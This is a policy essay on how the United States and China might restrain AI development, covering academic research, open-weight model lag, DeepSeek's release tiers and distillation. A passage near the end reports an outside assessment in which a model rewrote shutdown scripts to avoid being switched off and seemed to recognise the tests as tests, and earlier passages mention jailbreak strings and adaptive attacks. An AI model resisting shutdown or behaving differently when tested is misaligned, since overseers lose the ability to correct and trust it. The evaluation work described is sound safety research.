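Beijing has similar power over its institutions. The Communist Party's central leadership appoints the president of Tsinghua, and the Shanghai laboratory depends on public money. MERICS's *Profile* counts state-backed laboratories like Shanghai's among the leaders of advanced AI development in China, whereas large companies lead in the United States. If Chinese officials ordered such a laboratory to train a forbidden model, the rules of state responsibility would attribute the act to China.

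It can be unclear whether a government-funded institute counts as a state institute. LabIndex's *BAAI* describes the Beijing academy as a private non-profit body backed by the city and district governments. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations, as Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI*. The academy protested that it was a private research institution and that the decision had no factual basis, according to MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). A promise about "state institutes" would lead to the same dispute, so the two governments would do better to list the institutes by name.

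Chinese regulation currently leaves academic training and release largely unrestricted. Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempts research that isn't offered to the public, whether it is done by universities, research institutes, companies or industry associations. A university would lose the exemption if it opened a chatbot to the public, but would probably keep it if it only posted model weights.

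New rules on ethics review come closer to restraining research itself. The industry ministry and nine other agencies issued them on 3 April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives a full unofficial translation. They apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, including risks to public order, life and health. Universities, institutes and companies must set up ethics committees. Before a project begins, its leader must send the committee a risk assessment and a plan covering the algorithms, data, funding and expected uses. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or terminate them.

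This is the only general Chinese procedure that could stop a training run before it starts. It is also a weak one, because the first judge is a committee of the institution that wants to do the work. A second review, by experts whom the government organises, is compulsory for three kinds of project:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
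- highly autonomous decision-making systems for uses that involve safety or health risks.

Many general-purpose chatbots would fall into the second category, unless another approval process already covers their ethics. A model that is good at hacking or at designing pathogens fits none of the three well. But the ministries can change the list. They could, for example, add "training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP", which would require an outside review of every large academic or company run. The rules are still new, and in May the industry ministry began a pilot programme in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

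Officials would also have to reconsider what they pay for. In April 2025 the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission and the Shanghai laboratory jointly issued a call for research proposals, *关于发布 2025 年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）的通知* (2025). It offered 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each to as many as two projects on models that evolve by themselves. The sums are tiny, but many safety researchers consider self-improving AI a high priority for restraint. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also advocates a kind of restraint. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he wrote in the internet regulator's magazine that companies build models first and add safeguards later, and that China needs to stop treating safety as an afterthought.

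### What Washington controls

American universities have stronger legal protection. In 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which is still in force. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security requires control, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results are "ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community".

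Export regulations contain a matching exclusion, as Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains. Technology from fundamental research is exempt from the usual controls if the researchers intend to publish it. Unlike the exclusion for published files, this one also protects work in progress. For example, a professor can discuss an unfinished training method with a Chinese doctoral student. Without the exclusion, that conversation would count as an export to China if the method were a controlled technology.

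Researchers lose this shield if they accept limits on publication for national security or commercial reasons. If a federal agency wrote such a limit into a grant, the university would therefore be bound by contract, and its unpublished work could also become subject to export licensing. But the directive tells agencies not to restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. A president could revoke the directive without Congress, but the courts might still reject such limits. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause that required Stanford researchers to get approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. The judge treated the clause as an unlawful prior restraint, even though Stanford would have been taking government money.

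In recent years Washington has used grant conditions mainly to control whom American researchers work with. AAU, an association of leading research universities, notes that Congress has barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on a list of problematic foreign entities. A bill introduced in September 2025 would apply a similar ban to research grants across the government. Universities that break the terms of a grant can also face suits under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Washington can therefore impose conditions on academics and penalise those who ignore them, but none of these conditions limits the size of a model or the release of its weights.

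Conditions on computing would be simpler to add and easier to defend. Academics must apply for large allocations on federal supercomputers and say what they will run. The operator can see how many chips a project uses and refuse a job above an agreed size. Only a university rich enough to buy or rent its own chips could avoid these conditions.

Both governments currently use their money to encourage open release. Ai2's award was part of the White House's AI Action Plan, and the institute exists to publish. GeekWire reported that Ai2, despite the award, lost its chief executive and some of its top researchers to Microsoft in March 2026. Any restriction attached to an Ai2 grant would still have bound the institute, but not the people who left.

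### Methods that make training cheaper

University researchers rarely train the most capable models. They more often add to the risk by publishing methods that other developers use, though some groups have also built cheap reasoning models by training on the outputs of stronger ones.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued 36 pre-training advances that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how much compute its experiments took. About half of the advances would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, which a university department can afford.

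One of the 36 is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published in May 2022. It speeds up attention, the step in which a language model compares the tokens in a text with one another. A passage of 8,000 tokens can produce up to 64 million comparison scores, and the model repeats the step many times over. For a single token with scores s₁ to sₙ, the model uses those scores to average information v₁ to vₙ from the other tokens:

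output = (e^s₁ · v₁ + … + e^sₙ · vₙ) ÷ (e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ)

Standard software calculated every score, wrote them all to the chip's large but slow main memory, and then read them back to take the average, so the chip spent much of its time waiting. But the top and bottom of the fraction are both sums, so a chip can build them up a few tokens at a time. FlashAttention loads each block of tokens in turn into a small, fast memory on the chip, adds the block's contribution to two running totals, and throws the scores away. Google researchers had already published a version of the running totals, and the Stanford group designed its version around the chip's memory. The result is the same apart from rounding, so developers could adopt the program without worrying that it would make their models worse.

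The Stanford group reported training GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, up to three times as fast with FlashAttention as with a common alternative. The method spread quickly. The makers of PyTorch, the free software that most laboratories use for training, added it in March 2023, and Meta later used it for Llama 3. Barnett estimates that the original experiments took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP on the equivalent of eight A100 chips. Meta used roughly 60,000 times as much compute to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

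FlashAttention lets the same chips get through a training run's operations faster, without reducing the number of operations that a compute threshold counts. An inspector who had estimated the largest possible training run from the number of chips in a building would therefore have had to raise the estimate. A test for dangerous capabilities would not have caught FlashAttention either, because it is a way of doing arithmetic and has no capabilities to test.

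Universities produce fewer of these methods than their reputation suggests. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 to academia and the rest to industry. Four of the seven came from the United States, two from Britain and one from Germany, so if Washington and Beijing had banned their universities from publishing such methods, they would have held back four of the 36. The count leaves out closed models and everything developers do after pre-training. It also omits failed experiments, so each advance took more compute than the papers show. New methods are using more compute over time, and on current trends Barnett expects the typical advance in 2028 to need about 1,000 H100s, which would put more of this research out of universities' reach.

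### The recombinant DNA guidelines

American officials have used grants to restrain academic research for safety reasons before. In July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria could spread drug resistance or cancer genes. Scientists discussed the risks at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and in June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines.

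The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. They prohibited a few, such as copying the genes for potent toxins. Each university had to set up a committee to oversee the work. Institutions that received NIH grants had to comply or risk losing the money, but compliance was voluntary for private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to bind companies too, but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone within its limits.

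Losing grants was a real penalty, and it could apply to work done overseas. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and he lost federal research money for this. A grant condition on AI could similarly penalize an American professor who trained a forbidden model on rented chips in another country.

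The gap in coverage would matter far more for AI. In 1976 nearly everyone who could splice genes worked at a university or a public institute, and Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, was only a few months old. In AI the strongest developers are companies, and many take no research grants. Companies in the 1970s also had a reason to behave well, since a firm would eventually need Food and Drug Administration approval to sell insulin from altered bacteria. A startup that gives away model weights needs no such approval.

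The NIH's method of choosing what to restrict carries over better. It named kinds of experiment and matched precautions to the danger, then relaxed the guidelines from 1978 onwards as the feared accidents did not happen. China's ethics rules already combine institutional committees with a list that officials can revise. An American equivalent could require every federally funded group to get an outside test before releasing a model trained for biology or hacking. A stricter AI promise would depart from the NIH precedent on publication, because the NIH mostly left researchers free to publish what they had learned.

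### Should governments restrict publication?

The case for restricting papers as well as models begins with the fact that compute thresholds become outdated. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose two governments ban a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. After three years it would take about 3.7 × 10^24, close to what DeepSeek used for V3. After four it would take about 1.2 × 10^24, roughly what Ai2 used for Olmo 3. A ban that at first applied to a few companies would then have to cover a nonprofit with a thousand chips.

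Barnett concludes that limits on compute would need support from other measures, such as legal frameworks, and that safer development is probably worth some loss of speed in AI progress. In November 2025, he and colleagues at his institute published a draft treaty that would restrict research that makes powerful AI easier to build.

Governments can delay a paper when they recognise the danger. In late 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. The Dutch government required one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, to get an export licence before publishing. The board later changed its mind, the Dutch granted the licence, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Those papers described a particular pathogen that was obviously dangerous. Officials would have found it harder to see a danger in FlashAttention,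 a 2022 paper that described a faster way to calculate an average.

Supporters of openness reply that publication saves everyone effort and lets outsiders check developers' claims. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort, and argues that other groups need not repeat it once the results are public. That is a good argument for science, but it complicates restraint because a developer that either government wants to slow down can also skip that work. Ai2 cites as progress an architecture called Olmo Hybrid, which is in some cases about twice as efficient as its predecessors, and gains like this make a compute threshold less effective over time.

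The loss of safety research is a stronger objection. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used open-weight models to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safeguards. The same strings worked on closed models such as ChatGPT, and the group warned the companies before publishing. Without open weights and the right to publish, outsiders would have learned less about a flaw that attackers could have found themselves. Research is also hard to sort into safe and dangerous kinds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as safety work and later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract a mass market.

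A ban on papers would also leave the two governments knowing less about each other. The Shanghai laboratory publishes tests of how well language models resist attack and whether they would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Its risk framework assesses frontier models in seven areas and sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. American officials deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise would want more such research published, and they could hardly ask Beijing for it while forbidding their own universities to publish.

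## Must a promise bind developers that trail the frontier?

A pause of a few months can work even if it binds only frontier developers. A halt of several years must also cover trailing developers, because they would otherwise catch up and carry on. A promise meant to keep a particular dangerous ability away from criminals must cover them for the same reason. Neither needs to restrict developers who are still well below the limit.

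### What the promise is meant to prevent

Some dangers appear first in the most capable model, before anyone has learned to defend against them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. If both companies had held back, no trailing developer would have had an equivalent that month. For a danger like this, binding the leaders is enough until another developer approaches their level.

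A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network needs only a model that is good enough for the job, which may be far behind the best. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of short summaries, includes an example from October 2026. Researchers tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that trailed the best closed models at the time. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users, and it turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

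A promise that restrained only the leaders would leave a trailing developer free to publish such a model. It could also deprive defenders of warning. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. If the leaders never build the stronger model, an open-weight version may be the first anyone sees.

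In a race, each developer's position relative to the others is what matters. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much speed to give up for safety, and the team that is then fastest wins. Suppose one team would score 10 without precautions and its rival 7. The leader can give up as much as 3 for safety and still win, even if the rival gives up nothing. If a promise required the leader to give up 4, a rival that took no precautions would win, so the leader would resist the promise. Measured in time, the rival's lag is roughly how long the leader can wait alone and still win.

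### How long is the lag?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Besides AISI and Epoch AI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested leading Chinese models against American ones. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the lag from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

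| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best available each day, January to May | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, May | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
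| CAISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag between open-weight models and the frontier uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. They counted the time since that date as the day's lag, then averaged the daily lags.

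That method favors open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of the comparisons. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. Epoch AI gives two more reasons the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

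AISI tested the models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, and GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. AISI also let the models attack simulated networks. An attack on one of these, a corporate network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier.

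The range of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

It isn't clear that the lag has kept shrinking. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to the technology site The Decoder. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is near the top of AISI's range, though the two groups used different tests.

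CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the probability p of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses to report results, each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in five, GPT-5.5 would succeed about three times in four.

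By this measure V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI attributes the difference to its choice of tests, some of them private, which it fixed before seeing any results. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model was five months behind. A government could therefore defend a lag of two, five or eight months for the same model, so a promise that depended on the lag would have to specify both the test and who runs it.

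When the leaders have just made a big jump, a trailing developer can also be only a few months behind an older model but much further from matching the newest one. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

### Ninety days or three years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that frontier laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development faster than people can check the results.

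A single wait of 60 to 90 days doesn't need the cooperation of trailing developers if they are four to seven months behind the frontier, or about 120 to 210 days. If they keep advancing at their usual pace, they will still be at least 30 days behind after a 90-day wait, and could be as much as 150 days behind after a 60-day wait.

Frontier developers have already accepted delays of about this length without waiting for a promise from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training internally to meet its safety standards.

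But Amodei's wait would recur with each much stronger model, and the delays would add up. Two 60-day waits would use up a lag of 120 days. A lag of 210 days would run out during the fourth 60-day wait, or during the third if each wait were 90 days. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the leaders lose a full day of progress for each day of waiting, when in practice their researchers could keep working without the new model's help. Still, a rule that binds only the leaders may be unsafe by the fourth wait even if it is safe for the first.

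The leading developers' closest rivals are each other. In February 2026, Google released a model that scored about 156 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI released a model with a similar score in March, and Anthropic did the same in April. A laboratory that paused alone for 90 days could fall behind both rivals long before an open-weight developer caught up, so even a short pause has to bind every frontier developer.

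If the leaders halted for three years, trailing developers that kept their pace would catch up within about four to eight months. They would then have more than two years to pass the leaders and become the frontier developers themselves. Whether the promise then covered them would depend on its wording. The White House Accord names six companies, so it would not cover a startup that overtook them. A promise defined by a model's abilities would cover the startup as soon as it caught up.

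The simplest way to write a long halt is as a ceiling that applies to everyone. A developer well below the ceiling could go on training and publishing as before until it got close. Officials would mainly need to watch the developers approaching the ceiling, which is a much smaller job than supervising every startup and university group.

A ceiling on capability at the leaders' current level would suit Beijing better than Washington, because American companies would have to stop advancing while Chinese ones caught up. Washington might ask every developer to stop where it is, which would preserve the American lead, but Beijing would have little reason to sign. American companies would more easily accept a ban on publishing weights above an agreed level, because they could still train and sell stronger closed models. If both countries adopted such a ban, it could limit some misuse, but it would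 not slow the race to build more capable models.

### Cheaper training

A ceiling written in FLOP becomes weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years a model that once took C₀ operations takes:

C = C₀ ÷ r^t

Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in four years, so two governments that wanted to hold the permitted ability constant would have to cut their compute threshold by two thirds every year.

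How fast the required compute falls is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that it halves about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. After four years, the requirement could be as low as 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP or as high as 9.3 × 10^24. A university group with a thousand chips, at the speed assumed in earlier examples, would need four days at the low end and about nine months at the high end. Their data also ended in 2023, and they measured progress by how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular skill such as hacking may be quite different.

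Individual models can differ greatly from the average. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, from August 2025, with a score of 150 and a speculative training compute of about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148, a difference well within the margin of error, with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much compute. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only about 1.7 over that period. The rest of the reduction may come from a better design, heavier tuning for public tests or distillation. So a compute threshold that fell by a factor of three a year could still have missed Kimi K2.5.

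In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown analyze how falling costs, from cheaper chips as well as better methods, affect leaders and followers. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of ability, while the performance effect lets each developer get better results from the compute it already has.

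Suppose a company can train a model with 10^26 operations and a university can train one with 10^24. If efficiency triples in a year, the university can build a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 operations a year earlier, which brings an older level of ability within its reach. The company can build one that would have taken 3 × 10^26, which may have abilities nobody has seen before, so the university is no closer to the company. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the largest investors in compute will tend to discover new abilities first, which makes it particularly important for those investors to test their models and share what they learn. Governments can use the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences or slow its spread.

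That is a good argument for regulating the leaders first, but a ceiling stops the performance effect for them, because they aren't allowed to turn better methods into a more capable model. The access effect continues, so a developer with 1/3 of the leaders' compute can reach the ceiling after one year, one with 1/9 after two years, and one with 1/81 after four years. A government that began by watching a few companies would have many more to watch by the end of the halt.

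The models also get easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. A government that relied on cloud companies to prevent misuse would lose much of its control once criminals could run an equivalent model at home.

### Would followers slow down if the leaders stopped?

The usual reply is that the lag reflects how fast trailing developers move when they have somebody to follow. They know which abilities are possible because a leader has demonstrated them. They can train on the leaders' outputs, read their papers and hire their staff. If the leaders stopped, followers would have to make their own discoveries and their own expensive mistakes. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who say a shortage of computing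 power puts China roughly two years behind the United States. That estimate may be a better guide than Epoch AI's four months to how long a Chinese developer would need to pass the American leaders unaided.

Epoch AI's figures partly support the reply. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, although the frontier advanced a long way in that time. If followers progressed independently, one might expect the lag to vary more. But developers everywhere also learn from the same published research, which could keep their progress in step even if none of them were following another.

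Recent Chinese models give some reason to doubt the reply. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking by Epoch AI's measure. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its developer, Z.ai, said that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Z.ai got two months' worth of improvement without a new pre-training run. A halt on large runs alone would not have prevented this.

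The reply is more convincing as a reason followers would not pass the leaders during a halt than as a reason they would not catch up. American companies would presumably keep selling their existing models, and followers would run out of examples to learn from only once they had matched those. This should reassure a leader worried about racing, because it could probably wait somewhat longer than the measured lag before a follower passed it. It is little comfort about misuse, because followers could still match the models that worry officials most, which the leaders have already built.

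Nobody can measure how much halting the leaders would slow the followers without trying it. The two governments could start with a six-month halt for the leaders and have AISI, CAISI or a similar body test the best open-weight models every few weeks. If the followers kept up their pace, the governments would know before the leaders had lost their whole advantage, and could end the halt or apply it to everyone.

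### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its own policy for deciding which weights to release. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each one, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with frontier models that their developers keep behind a controlled service. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

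- **L1:** the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model equals or exceeds the best open-weight model but has not reached the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and obtain approval.
- **L3:** the model equals or exceeds the closed frontier. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its assessment shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and it must keep a written internal record of this.

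DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each danger (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). A model with ordinary scores in most subjects could still be rated L3 for biology. In this respect the policy is better designed than the ranking test in China's draft export catalogue, which identifies the ten most capable models overall.

DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to publish the weights. People who download the weights don't get the filters that block dangerous requests on DeepSeek's website, so the company says it will turn the filters off when it tests each model it plans to publish. If it only turned off the filters, the test would be easier to pass than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which researchers also trained the model to be more dangerous. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek's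 weights can train them the same way.

At DeepSeek, a committee of at least seven people must approve the release of weights in the L2 and L3 tiers. Its members come from management, security, legal, policy and product teams, among others, and the company may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the teams evaluating a model must be independent of those managing its release. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

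The policy is a real change for DeepSeek, which has published its main models freely. The company still defends open weights, but it now accepts that some models should stay on its servers. But the policy gives other governments little assurance. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. ChinaTechNews reports that future releases will include a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing, which outsiders could at least read. DeepSeek can also change the policy. Liu observes that nobody yet knows whether voluntary commitments like this will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

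### An outside test of a trailing model

A week before it published the policy, DeepSeek received an assessment of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance but had no say in the tests or findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Some of the policy's red lines also come from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

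Concordia AI compared the model with its April version, two other Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas Concordia tested, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. The model could help someone find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and could help with laboratory problems. These results would put the model in DeepSeek's L1 tier, which has the lightest rules.

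The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. When Concordia AI tested it without external safeguards, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. With safeguards, it did so in 12%. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's defences reduced its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the safeguards restored between 18 and 47 of those points. Users who run the weights themselves would have to supply their own safeguards.

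The 40% figure may not reflect how the model behaves in ordinary use, because Concordia AI found that it often showed signs of recognising the shutdown tests as tests. The testers also used the model through an online interface and did not retrain it, so they didn't measure how much worse a modified copy might be.

The assessment weakens the case for a promise on loss of control that binds only the leading developers. A less capable model may have a stronger tendency to resist shutdown than its rivals. V4 Pro showed only limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods, so its resistance to shutdown is not yet an emergency. But its developer could make a later version more capable without correcting that tendency, and tests that measure only abilities would miss it. DeepSeek's policy includes tests of a model's tendencies, though the three tiers depend on ability.

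### Who sets the level?

Measuring a new model against what is already open becomes a problem when many companies follow the same rule. The rule is appealing because if criminals can already download a model that is just as good at hacking, publishing another seems to add little danger.

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of hacking, and four companies each promise to publish nothing stronger than what is already open. If they keep the promise, the level stays at 50 until a fifth company, which has promised nothing, publishes a model that scores 60. The other four may then publish models that score up to 60 without breaking their word, although none of them has decided that 60 is safe. The limit rises again each time the fifth company publishes a stronger model. The most permissive developer therefore sets the limit for the other four, and it could be in China,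 the United States or a third country.

The Biden administration's export rule had a similar flaw, because a single strong open release would have freed closed models from control. DeepSeek's version is less strict than the four companies' promise and in one way safer. DeepSeek can publish a model stronger than any open one, but only after further analysis and approval. Once another company publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops into L1 and no longer needs those extra steps.

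The threshold for the top tier, L3, also moves with the best closed models. If those models score 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 80 is in L3. If an American company then releases a closed model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model drops to L2, although it is no less dangerous. If the leaders paused instead, the closed frontier would stay at 80, and DeepSeek's strictest rules would begin to apply as its models caught up. So a pause that formally bound only American companies could make DeepSeek more cautious about publishing, provided it kept its policy.

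A model that adds no new ability can still add danger if it is cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use advertised prices, and actual costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could make about 38 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. V4 Pro was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2, but it might be the better tool for an attack that needs many tries and little skill on each.

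The United States and China could avoid a moving limit by writing a fixed one into their promise. They would agree on a set of private tests for each danger, and on a score above which nobody in either country may publish weights, even if equally capable models are already available. The tests would need regular revision as people built better software around the models. If a developer in a third country published something stronger, the limit would do less to prevent misuse, but it would not change until both governments agreed to raise it.

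## Can a small developer catch up by training on a frontier model's outputs?

A small developer can come close to a frontier model in particular skills, such as maths or programming, by training its own model on the frontier model's answers, a method called distillation. It usually can't match the frontier model overall this way, and it needs a strong base model to start from, which most small developers would have to download. Because distillation needs only the access that customers have, a government could stop every frontier training run in its territory while companies there kept helping others catch up by selling access to their models.

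### From probabilities to answers

Distillation began as a way to shrink a model. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described how to train a small "student" to imitate a large "teacher". Suppose the teacher looks at a photograph and gives each possible label a score z. It converts the scores into probabilities p, using a setting T called the temperature:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

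If "dog" scores 10, "wolf" 6 and "cat" 2, then at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4 they are 67%, 24% and 9%. The student learns more from the second set, which shows more clearly that the animal looks more like a wolf than a cat. In the Google group's test on 10,000 handwritten digits, a small network trained in the normal way made 146 errors and the large teacher made 67. The same small network made 74 when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

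Customers of a closed language model usually receive its text without the full probabilities, so outsiders use a simpler method. They send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers, and train the student to predict the rest one token at a time. Since late 2024, the most valuable text has been the teacher's reasoning, the steps it writes before it answers. *Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (2026) argues that a student trained only on final answers tends to learn shortcuts that work on typical questions but fail on longer or altered ones. Partly for this reason, developers of closed models often show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full version.

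A teacher model can also grade the student model's attempts. The student's developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward the attempts with better grades, so the student can improve at tasks the teacher never demonstrated.

### Why it is cheap

Distillation lets a developer skip the search for good answers. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, a developer using reinforcement learning must run about a hundred attempts to get one success for the model to learn from. A developer who distils the finished model may need only one answer from it.

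The best-known example is s1, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published at the end of January 2025. They gathered 59,000 questions, picked 1,000 that were hard and varied, and collected worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. They then trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these for 26 minutes, using 16 H100 chips. Before training, the model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Afterwards it solved 15, or 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped.

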